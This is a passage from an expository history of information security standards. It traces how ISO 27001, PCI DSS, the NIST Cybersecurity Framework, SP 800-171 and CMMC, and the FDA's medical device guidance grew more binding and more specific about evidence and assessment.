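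The same revision changed the role of Annex A. In 2005 an organisation had to select suitable controls from the annex. Since 2013 it has designed its own controls or taken them from another source, then checked them against the annex. BSI's comparison of the two texts marks the duty to select from Annex A as deleted. Other deletions include the four compulsory written procedures and the duty to keep records of all significant security incidents.

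The shorter lists of controls do not necessarily require less work. The 2013 revision reduced the total but added 11 controls, several of them on secure software development and suppliers. The 2022 revision added another 11, including threat intelligence, cloud services, data masking, web filtering and secure coding, and merged many of the older ones. An organisation that had justified its position on 114 controls now had to do so on 93, some of which combined several earlier duties.

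The required documents changed much less. For the 2022 edition, ISO27001security counts fourteen items:

- the scope, the security policy and the security objectives
- the risk assessment process, and the risk treatment process with its Statement of Applicability
- the results of assessing the risks, and of treating them
- evidence that security staff are competent
- documents for planning and controlling operations, and any others the organisation finds necessary
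- results of monitoring, internal audits and management reviews
- records of nonconformities and how the organisation corrected them

All fourteen items were already in the 2013 edition. The British edition of 2002 required the policy, scope, risk assessment report, risk treatment plan and Statement of Applicability, along with procedures and records. The increase from nine items to fourteen is mostly a change in how the text lists them, because the 2005 item on records already covered audits, reviews and training. Some changes had little to do with security. The 2013 edition adopted a structure common to ISO's management standards, which ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI, also follows. A 2024 amendment requires organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant to their security management.

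The wording changed little on the four scales of hardening, and in places it softened. The 2005 edition prescribed more of the method and paperwork than later editions did. Most of the hardening came from outside the text, as independent auditors began checking organisations against it and customers began to care about the result.

Some may also have come from auditors' habits, which would not be visible in the text. Black described regulators settling on exact readings of vague words, and something similar seems to have happened here. In 2022 experts on the ISO committee began drafting unofficial notes for certification auditors. One note explains that Annex A is not a comprehensive set of required controls, which suggests that some auditors or clients had misunderstood this.

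### Buyers, laws and the 2025 deadline

ISO does not issue certificates, and the demand for them comes mainly from buyers. In the 1990s, the bank in Silva and colleagues' account could rely on its right to audit its partners. But such audits require auditors, and a supplier with 200 customers would not want 200 separate audits. A certificate lets all the customers rely on one audit. ISO27001security reports that organisations increasingly demand certification from suppliers and business partners because they worry about supply chain security.

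Governments have also gone further since the DTI's cautious answer in 1993. Humphries writes that laws, regulations and commercial contracts in many countries now refer to ISO 27001, and that some mandate it while others only strongly recommend it. The article gives no examples, so it doesn't show how often the certificate is compulsory. It also claims that over 500,000 organisations have received certificates in 25 years. ISO's 2023 survey found nearly 50,000 organisations with valid certificates, so the larger figure must include many that have lapsed, and may count renewals.

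The change to the 2022 edition showed how much force the certificate had acquired. The International Accreditation Forum, not ISO, set the deadline of 31 October 2025, when certificates under the 2013 edition expired. To stay certified, organisations had to compare their controls with the new list, rewrite the Statement of Applicability and pass a transition audit. The retailer would have had to renumber its entry on software flaws from A.12.6.1 to 8.8 and decide, with reasons, whether each of the 11 new controls applied. A company that kept every safeguard running but missed the audit would have lost its certificate, and perhaps the contracts that depended on it.

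## 2004 to 2025: the card industry's security rules and the tests attached to them

The card industry began with rules, whereas the FDA and BSI began with advice and added requirements later. Version 1.0 of PCI DSS, dated 15 December 2004, required passwords of at least seven characters, a new password every 90 days and a lockout after six failed attempts. Companies had to log visitors and keep the log for three months. The PCI Security Standards Council inherited this text from Visa, which held the copyright, and still organizes the standard under 12 headings similar to the originals.

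The 2004 text of PCI DSS was 12 pages long and gave no steps for checking compliance. Version 4.0.1, from June 2024, has more than 380 pages, and much of the growth is testing procedures and explanations. The standard required fairly specific actions from the start, but only later became specific about the evidence for them.

### How the rules reach a shop

Computerworld's *Analysts* (2006) reported that the card brands expected every company that handles credit cards to meet the 12 requirements by June 2005. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa promoted the standard, and in September 2006 they created the Council to manage it. Version 1.1 came out at the same time.

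A card brand sets rules for the acquirers, and each acquirer writes compliance into its contracts with merchants. Version 1.0 of the standard required merchants to extend these obligations by contract to any outside firm with access to card data, such as a website host. After an intrusion, that firm had to give a representative of the card industry full access for a security review. None of this needed a statute, because a shop cannot take cards without an acquirer and so few could treat the standard as optional.

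Card brands sort merchants into levels by the number of payments they process each year, and the level decides how a merchant proves compliance. At Visa, a merchant with more than six million transactions a year needs a yearly on-site assessment by an outside assessor, according to ComplianceCheckup's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Compliance Checklist* (2026). Smaller merchants can usually assess themselves with a Self-Assessment Questionnaire, which the PCI Security Standards Council publishes in several versions for different ways of taking payment. An online shop that leaves card handling to a payment company uses the short Questionnaire A. Version 4.0 added a requirement that these shops have a Council-approved vendor scan their sites for known flaws every three months, as the Council explained in a 2024 interview with an assessor.

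Suppose the retailer with 300 servers takes eight million Visa payments a year. It hires a Qualified Security Assessor, a security firm the Council has approved to check compliance. The assessor confirms which systems hold card data or could affect its security, tests them and writes the Report on Compliance. The retailer then sends its acquirer the attestation and any other documents the acquirer requests. A safeguard the retailer plans to install next month counts as missing until it is running and the assessor has tested it. A practitioner's online guide, *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2026) by shashankvaidya99, puts the report at about 300 pages. An assessment covers only a limited period, and both the payment processor Heartland and the retailer Target suffered large breaches after passing one.

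### Tests beside the requirements

In 2006 assessors worked from the Security Audit Procedures, a document separate from the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council merged the two in version 1.2, in October 2008, to remove duplication, according to the change history in its *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2010). From then on a company could read the steps its assessor would take next to each requirement.

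The PCI Security Standards Council then regulated how assessors reported their work. Its 113-page *ROC Reporting Instructions for PCI DSS v2.0* (2011) showed, for each test, whether the assessor had to inspect settings, read documents, interview staff, watch a process or identify a sample. Assessors could not just write "in place" against a requirement. The Council has since made its report template compulsory, and assessors must record each test and its result.

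Over time, some tests came to include duties that the requirements left out. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) lists several that the Council moved into the requirements. One was to lock consoles in sensitive areas (the screens and keyboards attached directly to servers) when nobody is using them. Another was for service providers to advise their customers on changing passwords. A company that read only the requirements would have missed both, although its assessor would have checked them.

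In *PCI DSS v4.0 Highlights*, Lauren Holloway, the Council's director of data security standards, listed more flexibility and stronger validation among the goals of version 4.0. The Council removed references to sampling from the tests so that assessors could choose samples to suit what they were checking. It also advised assessors to check every item when an automated tool could do so quickly.

While the tests multiplied, the rules moved in both directions.

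| | Version 1.0 (2004) | Version 1.1 (2006) | Versions 4.0 and 4.0.1 (2022 and 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum password length | 7 characters | 7 | 12 since 31 March 2025, or 8 if the system cannot support 12 |
| Failed logins before a lockout | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Review of firewall rules | Periodic | Every quarter | Every six months |
| Comparison of critical files, to spot tampering | Daily | Weekly | Weekly |
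| Patches due within a month | All relevant ones | All relevant ones | Critical and high-risk in 4.0, critical only in 4.0.1 |
| Penetration test | Yearly | Yearly, on both network and applications | The same, with a documented method and results kept for 12 months |
| Login with more than one proof of identity | Remote access | Remote access | Nearly all access to card data systems since 31 March 2025 |

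The 2004 text already included two-factor login and penetration tests, in which a hired tester tries to break in as an attacker would, though people sometimes describe both as later additions. Later versions specified the tests in more detail and applied the two-factor rule to more people. Version 3.2, in April 2016, extended the rule to administrators already inside the company's network, and version 4.0 extended it to everyone entering the systems that hold card data. The Council then exempted accounts that use only phishing-resistant login methods, according to SecurityMetrics' *Updates to PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

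The standard's technical terms became less specific. In 2004 it named particular cryptographic technologies, including SSL for data in transit and SHA-1 and Triple-DES for stored card numbers. These choices became outdated. Version 1.1 replaced the named ciphers for stored data with "strong cryptography", and version 4.0.1 has a separate appendix on SSL for older card terminals. In 2022 the Council also replaced "firewalls" with "network security controls" and "anti-virus" with "anti-malware" so that companies could use newer tools. Assessors now follow more detailed steps than in 2004, but the requirements they check often leave the choice of technology open.

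### Log review in every version

Computers keep logs of who signed in, what they opened and what failed. Intruders often leave traces in these logs, but someone has to check them. PCI DSS has required companies to review their logs since 2004, but the evidence required to show that they do so has changed.

| Version | What the company must do | How an assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, December 2004 | Review logs of all system components daily; reviews "should" include security servers | No tests in the standard itself |
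| 1.1, September 2006 | The same, but reviews "must" include security servers | Separate audit procedures |
| 1.2, October 2008, and 2.0, October 2010 | Almost unchanged | Tests beside the requirement; reporting instructions from 2011 |
| 3.0, November 2013, to 3.2.1, May 2018 | Review the most important logs daily and others periodically; follow up anything unusual | Separate tests for each part, including a check of the risk assessment |
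| 4.0, March 2022, and 4.0.1, June 2024 | The same; since 31 March 2025, also use automated tools and justify the interval for periodic reviews | Adds tests of the tools and of the written justification |

Version 1.1 of the *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2006) changed "should" to "must". It also changed the rule on keeping logs. The 2004 version required a company to keep a log for a period "consistent with its effective use" and noted that a year was usual. Version 1.1 made a year the minimum and required the most recent three months to be available online.

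Companies soon needed documents to match the card industry's rules. In *Complete PCI DSS Log Review Procedures*, a specialist's guide, Chuvakin (2010) concluded that a logging policy had to cover at least what to log, how to collect and keep the logs, how to protect them and how to review them. Chuvakin invited readers to adopt the procedures and noted that the logging requirements had hardly changed in version 2.0 of PCI DSS.

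Reading every log on 300 servers every day takes a lot of work, and most entries record nothing of interest. Version 3.0 narrowed the daily duty. *How to Prioritize Log Review*, advice from the assessor firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that companies review security events, and logs from critical systems and systems that handle card data, at least daily. They use a risk analysis to decide how often to review the rest. Stanford UIT's *Security Logs Events Policy* follows the same scheme and uses an annual risk assessment to set the interval for other systems.

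The Council then published a supplement on the subject, *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016). The supplement is one of more than 60 guidance documents on the Council's website and cannot add to the requirements.

Version 1.1 said that companies "may" use software to collect and search their logs. Since 31 March 2025 they must use automated tools to review them. The PCI Security Standards Council justifies the change by saying that the amount of data makes manual review difficult even for one or two systems.

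The current tests require more documents for the less important logs, which the retailer may review less often, than for the logs it must review daily. For the daily reviews, the assessor reads the retailer's procedure, watches the process and interviews the staff who do the work. For the less important logs, the assessor also examines written results of past reviews. If the retailer reviews the logs of its staff-canteen server every two weeks, it must also produce a targeted risk analysis, a short written study of one requirement. The analysis names what the retailer is protecting and from what threats, and explains why a review every two weeks is enough. The retailer must revisit the analysis every year, and the assessor compares the dates of the log reviews with the interval in the analysis.

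### Best practice until a stated date

By 2006 the Council was already setting future dates for requirements to take effect. Version 1.1 told companies to protect their public web applications by having a specialist firm review the code or by installing a firewall designed for such applications. This was a best practice until 30 June 2008 and a requirement afterwards. Version 4.0 also set a future date, 31 March 2025, for removing the option of periodic review. Since then, companies have needed an automated system that continually detects and blocks attacks on these applications.

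Version 4.0 future-dated far more requirements than earlier versions had. Of its 64 new requirements, 13 applied immediately to anyone assessed against the new version, and 51 remained best practice for three years. A Council presentation, Bloomfield's *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council* (2025), lists 53 of the 64 as applying to all companies and 11 as applying only to service providers. The Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, gives 51 and 13, which is probably a confusion with the split by date.

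Ten of the 13 immediate requirements repeated the same duty under different headings. Companies had to document and assign responsibility for each group of security tasks and make sure the people responsible understood it. The other three included confirming the scope of the assessment every year. A company could prepare most of this with documents and meetings.

Many of the 51 delayed requirements needed new technology or changes to working systems. Two concern scripts, small programs that run in a shopper's browser when a payment page loads. A thief who adds or alters a script may copy card numbers as customers type them, even if the shop's database is secure. Companies must now manage every script on their payment pages and use a tool that warns them if someone changes a page without permission. The retailer would have to list the scripts its marketing and payment teams had added over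 the years before it could tell which ones belonged there.

A delay also lets the Council extend a requirement to more companies. Service providers already had to detect and respond promptly to failures in critical security systems, such as a logging system that stops recording. Since 31 March 2025 all companies that must meet the standard have had to do the same, and the list of systems has grown by two.

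Eight months before the deadline, Michael Aminzade of VikingCloud, the assessor the Council interviewed in 2024, was already advising customers to check themselves against the delayed requirements. Assessors earn money from such work, but the advice was sensible because buying and installing a system can take months.

### Compensating controls and the customized approach

Some companies cannot follow a requirement, and others would rather meet its purpose in another way. The standard provides for each case separately.

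As early as version 1.1, the standard had an appendix on compensating controls, written mainly for companies that could not encrypt stored card numbers. Such a company had to analyse the risk and have a genuine technical or business constraint. It also had to add protections beyond those the standard already required, such as isolating the database further, restricting who and what could connect to it, and blocking common attacks.

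The current worksheet has six headings, under which the company describes the constraint, the replacement control, the objective, any added risk, how it tested the control and how it will maintain it. The replacement control must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence.

Version 4.0, released in March 2022, introduced the customized approach, which lets a company meet a requirement's stated objective by its own methods. According to the Data Protection Report, the Council describes the intended users as "risk-mature entities", such as companies with a dedicated risk-management department. Merchants that assess themselves cannot use the approach unless they bring in a trained assessor. A few requirements are not eligible, including the ban on keeping the three- or four-digit card code after a payment has gone through.

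Take the daily log review. Its stated objective is that a company quickly identifies potentially suspicious activity, to limit the damage. Suppose the retailer wants to stop reviewing its web servers' logs every day. Software would erase each web server every four hours and rebuild it from a verified copy, and an alarm would reach the night staff whenever an unknown program started. Under the customized approach, the retailer would need four sets of evidence:

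1. **A controls matrix.** This describes the control, where it runs, who is responsible for it and how it meets the objective.
2. **A targeted risk analysis.** This describes the harm that daily review helps to prevent, here an intruder who goes unnoticed, and assesses how likely it would be under the new method and how much card data it could expose. Senior managers must approve the evidence, and the retailer must repeat the analysis at least once a year.
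3. **Test results.** The retailer might start an unknown program on five servers and record the method, the date, the servers and how long the alarm took.
4. **Evidence that the control still works.** This could be a year of alarm records and repeat tests.

The assessor reads all of this, designs and documents tests for this control, and carries them out. If the assessor helped to design the control, someone else must test it.

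| | Daily review as written | Compensating control | Customized approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company uses it | By default | A documented constraint prevents the ordinary method | The company prefers another method |
| What it must satisfy | The requirement's text | The requirement's intent and rigor | The stated objective |
| Main documents | Review procedure | Six-part worksheet, updated yearly | Matrix, risk analysis, test results and continuing evidence |
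| Source of the assessor's tests | The standard | The worksheet and the control itself | The assessor designs them |
| Open to merchants that assess themselves | Yes | Yes | No |

Greater freedom meant more paperwork in this case. The retailer would replace a procedure and two printed tests with four sets of evidence and a new set of tests. The Council required this because an assessor cannot check an unfamiliar control against a fixed list. Under the rule on less important logs, the retailer likewise chooses the interval and must then justify it.

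But a looser rule does not always require extra documents. The Council required no new analysis when it raised the lockout limit from six attempts to ten, or when it went back to applying the one-month deadline only to critical patches. In both cases it made the decision itself and gave assessors a new number to check. Companies have to produce extra documents when they make the decision and an outsider has to judge it. The texts show what a company must write, but not how many hours the work takes or whether the control is better than the one it replaced.

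The Council found that people often misunderstood the difference between compensating controls and the customized approach, so it explained it again in June 2026 in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*. A company may use both for the same requirement on different systems if it documents each separately. According to the guidance, incomplete documents may leave an assessor unable to confirm that a control works. The documents must make sense without unwritten background, so an engineer's explanation in a meeting would not make up for missing information.

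### Comments and guidance in 2026

By late November 2026 the Council had not published a successor to version 4.0.1, but it had begun work on one. From 3 June to 20 July it invited comments on the current text, including ideas for supporting new technology and AI (*Request for Comments*). Only eligible stakeholders could take part, and they had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before downloading the review document.

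The Council's other publications on the standard that year helped companies apply the existing version. In July, *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) introduced a document that matches the card industry's requirements to NIST's voluntary framework. In November, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers* (Malone, 2026) announced advice on relationships between companies and their suppliers.

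## 2013 to 2026: the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the laws that made use of it

The voluntary framework that the PCI Security Standards Council matched to its rules in July 2026 exists because the US Congress could not agree on a law. In 2012 Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins sponsored a bill to protect critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, banks and other systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. The original bill gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate the companies that run these systems. To win over opponents, negotiators replaced that power with voluntary standards and incentives for meeting them, according to Congressional Digest. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still objected that the government would be too involved in writing the standards. On 2 August the sponsors needed 60 votes to end debate and got 52 (Rosenzweig,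 *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, 2012). A second attempt in November got 51.

President Obama then issued an executive order, which directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave NIST a year to produce a framework built as far as possible from existing industry standards, with guidance on measuring how well an organisation had implemented it. The order could not give agencies new authority, but it required those that already regulated critical infrastructure to report whether they had clear authority to base requirements on the framework.

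Supporters of regulation argued that voluntary efforts had not protected infrastructure well enough, and that binding rules worked for electricity and financial services. Opponents expected more federal requirements to be costly and ineffective and to slow innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) also records a worry that the order would make a law less likely. In May 2014 the White House announced that existing regulation and voluntary partnerships were enough for the agencies it had reviewed. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act that December, but it only gave NIST a continuing duty to support voluntary standards.

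### From a function down to a single outcome

NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014), now known as version 1.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, has five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories, which are short statements of results. For example, the Data Security category of the Protect function includes the subcategory "Data-at-rest is protected", which refers to stored data.

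NIST printed informative references beside each subcategory, pointing to passages in other standards that describe a way to reach the result. For stored data, they included a control from ISO 27001 and one from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls for federal agencies. The references contain much of the detail that the subcategories leave out. But NIST called them illustrative, so an organisation may follow ISO 27001, the federal catalogue or neither.

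A profile is an organisation's selection of outcomes. The retailer with 300 servers might write a current profile, which records that it encrypts its customer database but not its backup copies, and a target profile in which it encrypts both. It would then put the missing encryption into an action plan with a cost and a priority. It could instead decide that a locked room protects the backups well enough and spend the money elsewhere. NIST prescribed no template for profiles, and nobody outside the retailer sees them unless the retailer shares them.

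Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation manages its security risks. At tier 1, Partial, it deals with them case by case. At tier 4, Adaptive, it keeps adjusting its practices to new threats and past incidents. Organisations choose their own tier, and NIST wrote in 2014 that tiers are not maturity levels. An organisation succeeds by achieving the outcomes in its target profile, whatever its tier.

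### Three versions and one outcome

| | 1.0, February 2014 | 1.1, April 2018 | 2.0, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 5 | 5 | 6, with Govern |
| Categories | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| Subcategories | 98 | 108 | 106 |
| Supply chain | No category | A category under Identify, with 5 subcategories | A category under Govern, with 10 subcategories |
| Informative references | Printed in the text | Printed in the text | Online |
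| Implementation examples | None | None | Online |
| Outcome for stored data | "Data-at-rest is protected" | Same | "The confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected" |
| Documents every user must produce | None | None | None |

NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), version 1.1, added the supply chain category and outcomes on checking users' identities, and remained compatible with the original version. NIST (2024) made larger changes in version 2.0. It dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title, since organisations of every kind were using the framework, and created the Govern function. Govern's 31 subcategories, out of 106 in total, cover matters such as who is responsible for security, how much risk the leadership will accept and whether it reviews the results. Some came from Identify, which had included governance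 and risk strategy since 2014. The total number of subcategories fell slightly because NIST merged and moved older outcomes, which left gaps in the numbering. NIST used the same arrangement of functions, categories and subcategories in its AI Risk Management Framework.

The framework's supply chain outcomes concern what an organisation demands of its suppliers. One is that organisations write security requirements into supplier contracts. Others cover checks before signing, monitoring during the relationship and plans for after it ends. A company that adopts these outcomes voluntarily may therefore impose binding terms on a supplier that never chose the framework.

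The outcome for stored data became broader in 2024 but barely more specific. Encrypting the customer database protects its confidentiality, but under the new wording the retailer must also consider availability, which would be lost if a fire destroyed the only copy. The text still does not specify which data to protect, how, by when, or what record would prove the result. PCI DSS, by contrast, requires a company to make stored card numbers unreadable and sets out steps for the assessor to check this.

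NIST put more practical advice in the implementation examples, such as encrypting the whole disk on laptops and other user devices. It warned that the examples are not a baseline of required actions. Because the examples are online, NIST can revise them without reissuing the framework.

Some subcategories describe records. One outcome in version 1.0 is that an organisation has inventoried its physical devices, and version 2.0 calls for it to maintain inventories of its hardware. An outsider could ask to see such a list, but the organisation decides which outcomes go into its target profile and may judge an informal list good enough.

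### The measurements NIST took out

In January 2017 NIST published a draft of version 1.1 that introduced methods for measuring how well organisations were doing, according to its *Framework Development Archive*. It then removed that language for further discussion, a decision that Matthew Barrett, who managed the framework at NIST, explained in the Washington Examiner's *A small agency's framework of cyber standards has big role*. Industry was also worried that regulators might use the framework's language about compliance.

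The final text of version 1.1 kept a section on self-assessment, which encourages organisations to devise their own measures and to be clear about the limits of those measures. NIST also added a warning that the phrase "compliance with the Framework" can be confusing, because organisations use the framework in so many ways. An organisation can use the framework to list its own security requirements and then comply with those, but NIST set no pass mark for the framework.

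A company can still truthfully say that it uses the framework while its security gets no better, a problem critics had already raised. In 2018 Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon official, went further and urged Congress to make the framework mandatory for critical infrastructure. Vikram Phatak, whose company tested security products, praised the framework but warned against regulators turning it into a checklist. The framework itself has stayed at or near the soft end of the four scales of hardening since 2014.

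### Orders, regulators, contracts and a safe harbour

President Trump's Executive Order 13800, of May 2017, required the head of each federal agency to use the framework. Within 90 days, each had to send the Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office a report on the agency's risks. The report had to record the risks the agency had chosen to accept, including flaws it had not fixed, and its plan for implementing the framework. The order thus made a voluntary framework mandatory for federal agencies without changing NIST's text.

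The order also affected companies that sell security products. Barrett told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that vendors had begun matching their products to individual subcategories, and he assumed that the order had been the tipping point for many of them. A maker of encrypted drives, for example, might advertise that its drives met the subcategory on stored data. Such claims help buyers find products, but a drive maker cannot know whether a buyer has encrypted the right data.

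*5 Years of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (Stanganelli, 2019) describes the framework as a "pseudo-law". Stanganelli, an attorney, wrote that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and several financial regulators measured companies under investigation against it. The FTC described its own approach more cautiously in 2016, when a staff attorney wrote on the agency's blog that there is no such thing as complying with the framework. The FTC asks whether a company's security was reasonable, and the attorney explained that the framework's functions fit that question well.

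A company under FTC investigation therefore has to produce whatever records support its case, such as risk assessments, logs and proof that it fixed known flaws. If it settles, the requirements become specific. FTC orders in data security cases commonly require a written security programme and an independent assessment every two years, often for 20 years. As with legal standards in Kaplow's account, these details are set only after the conduct has taken place.

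New York's financial regulator set its requirements in advance, in a 2017 cybersecurity regulation. Banks, insurers and other licensed firms must run a programme that identifies risks, defends against them, detects attacks, responds and recovers. These steps closely follow NIST's five functions, though the regulation does not adopt the framework by name. Firms must file a signed statement about their compliance each year and keep the supporting records for five years. The regulation also has more specific rules, such as those on penetration testing and login.

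According to Stanganelli, some agencies made the framework mandatory for their contractors, and insurers came close to requiring it for cyber coverage. Insurers typically ask applicants to complete a questionnaire about their safeguards. A customer can ask for a current profile, which NIST recommends as a way to show business partners what an organisation has achieved. Neither document involves an outside test unless the insurer or customer demands one. The federal government has also used its buying power to influence software suppliers, under Executive Order 14028 of 2021.

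Ohio's Data Protection Act, a safe harbour law in force since November 2018, gives businesses a defence if they are sued after a data breach for failing to put reasonable security controls in place. To use the defence, a business must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the ISO 27000 family. PCI DSS counts only in combination with another recognised framework.

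If thieves stole the customer database and shoppers sued the retailer in Ohio, the retailer would have to produce its written programme and prove that it had followed it before the breach. A target profile might show which outcomes the retailer had chosen, but the retailer would need records of encryption, staff training and repairs to show that it had acted on them. The Ohio law therefore requires a written programme, which NIST's framework does not. When NIST revises the framework, a business that relies on it has a year to update its programme to match, so the deadline for version 2.0 was February 2025.

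The safe harbour is limited. The Act sets no minimum standard and does not require businesses to have a programme. It does not protect them from claims for breach of contract. A court still has to decide whether a business's programme reasonably conformed, and no certificate settles the matter beforehand. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021. Connecticut's protects businesses only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant.

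### SP 800-171: the contractor's own word

NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015. It lists security requirements for private companies that store or handle controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings for military equipment. The version that defence contracts use has 110 requirements.

Many of the requirements are as brief as the framework's outcomes. Under one, contractors must protect the confidentiality of this information "at rest", meaning in storage. A stricter requirement is that any encryption a contractor relies on to protect the information must have passed validation under the federal cryptography standard. A machine shop that encrypts its drawings with an excellent but unvalidated product does not meet it. Contractors must also write a system security plan that describes how they meet each requirement.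 In 2018 NIST added a companion volume, SP 800-171A, with steps for assessors to examine records, interview staff and test systems.

Defence contracts made the list binding. A clause required contractors that handled such information to implement SP 800-171 by 31 December 2017. At first, the Defense Department accepted a company's signature on the contract as its commitment to comply and did not require an outside check before work began.

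In 2019, auditors from the department's inspector general visited contractors to check those promises and found that the companies did not consistently implement the required controls. Weaknesses included missing multifactor login, weak passwords and known flaws left unrepaired. The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process to verify a company's security before awarding the work.

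In late November 2020 the department began asking contractors to score themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the worst possible score is −203. It enters the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A low score did not by itself rule a company out, and Tevora, a security consultancy, notes that contractors could report imperfect scores as long as they submitted them.

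A self-reported score gave the government something to check later, as the case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for payment. The settlement also covered the fact that the company did not have complete written security plans for its systems until 2021. One case cannot establish how common false scores are, but this one shows that an unchecked self-assessment can be wrong by 246 points.

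### The certificate, and the pause

The department had announced its response, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 2019, before it collected any scores. The first version, in January 2020, would have required every contractor to pass an outside assessment. In November 2021 the department revised the plan, cutting its five levels to three and letting many companies assess themselves.

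Level 1 covers ordinary contract information not meant for the public and requires 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, adds 24 requirements, and government staff assess them. Depending on the contract, a Level 2 company either assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor (a C3PAO). In either case, a senior company official must affirm its compliance each year.

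The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, planned to introduce the requirements in four phases.

| Phase | Planned start | What contracts may require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and outside certification for some priority programmes |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 |
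| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The full programme |

The first phase began on schedule. The Department of War's *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025) reminded contractors to file their affirmations along with their assessments. According to the law firm Dorsey (2025), contractors must now affirm their status to win new covered contracts or extend some existing ones. The self-assessment has also become harder to pass. A Level 2 company that scores at least 88 may leave some less important requirements unfinished, but it must complete them within 180 days. Previously, a contractor could report a much lower score and still be eligible.

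According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the requirements also apply to subcontractors, but only those that process, store or transmit the information in question. For example, a machine shop that receives the drawings needs the matching level.

The second phase, which would have made outside certification the usual requirement for Level 2 work, was due to start on 10 November 2026. SecurityMetrics reported that the department had paused it as of July. If that is right, the programme was still in its first phase in late 2026, and most contractors were again assessing their own compliance, though a named official had to affirm it and a false affirmation could lead to liability.

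## 2014 to 2026: medical device cybersecurity, from advice to an act of Congress

Defence contractors vouch for a long list of safeguards at once. Medical device makers now have a narrower duty to hand over a list of the components in their software, called a software bill of materials (SBOM). The FDA's 2014 security guidance did not mention SBOMs, but since 2023 makers have had to include one in any application to sell a device that can connect to the internet.

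### What the list contains and how a hospital could use it

The maker of an infusion pump writes only some of the pump's software. It buys an operating system, licenses some programs and downloads others free of charge, and each of those may contain code from somewhere else. The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set seven basic fields for describing each component, such as a small program in the pump that compresses data.

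| Field | What it records | Entry for Squash |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who made the component | Northfield Software |
| Component name | What the supplier calls it | Squash |
| Version | Which release the product uses | 1.0.8 |
| Other unique identifiers | A code that databases of known flaws may also use | pkg:generic/squash@1.0.8 |
| Dependency relationship | Which software contains it | Part of WireNet 2.3, which is part of the pump's control program |
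| Author of the data | Who compiled the entry | The pump's maker |
| Timestamp | When the author compiled it | 4 May 2026, 09:12 |

Now suppose a researcher reports that every version of Squash before 1.0.9 lets an attacker take control of a machine. A hospital that has collected bills for its equipment would proceed like this:

1. Its software searches all the bills for Squash and finds it in the pump and in a patient monitor.
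2. It compares versions. The monitor uses 1.0.9 and is safe, but the pump uses 1.0.8.
3. The hospital asks the pump's maker whether an attacker could reach the flaw. If the pump uses Squash only to unpack updates that carry the maker's digital signature, the danger may be small.
4. If the danger is real, the hospital isolates the pumps from the rest of its network until the maker supplies a patch.

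Without the bills, the hospital would have to write to every supplier. The pump's maker might not know the answer either, because it chose WireNet, which came with Squash.

The list shows where to look, but people still have to judge the risk. It also works only if it is complete, because a hospital that doesn't find Squash in a bill will assume the device is safe. Counting known flaws is also a poor way to compare products. The Department of Commerce pointed out that a component with many disclosed flaws may be less risky than one with few, because researchers are examining it and its supplier is reporting what they find.

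### Five recommended documents, and then a sixth

Fears about hacked devices were already common in 2014. Former US Vice President Dick Cheney had revealed that a cardiologist disabled a wireless feature of his defibrillator to prevent hacking. According to the law firm Hall Render, hospitals had reported hacked X-ray and CT scanners, and people also worried about pumps and pacemakers.

That October the FDA issued *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014). In seven pages, it recommended that makers organise their work around the five functions of the NIST framework, then eight months old, and submit five things:

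- a list of the security risks they had considered and the safeguards they had chosen, with reasons
- a matrix linking the safeguards to the risks
- a summary of their plan for supplying updates and patches
- a summary of how they kept the software free of tampering until the device left their control
- instructions for users, for example on antivirus software and firewalls

As in all FDA guidance, "should" meant only a recommendation. In 2016 the agency added guidance on devices already in use. It distinguished flaws whose risk is under control from those that present an "uncontrolled risk", a phrase Congress later put into law.

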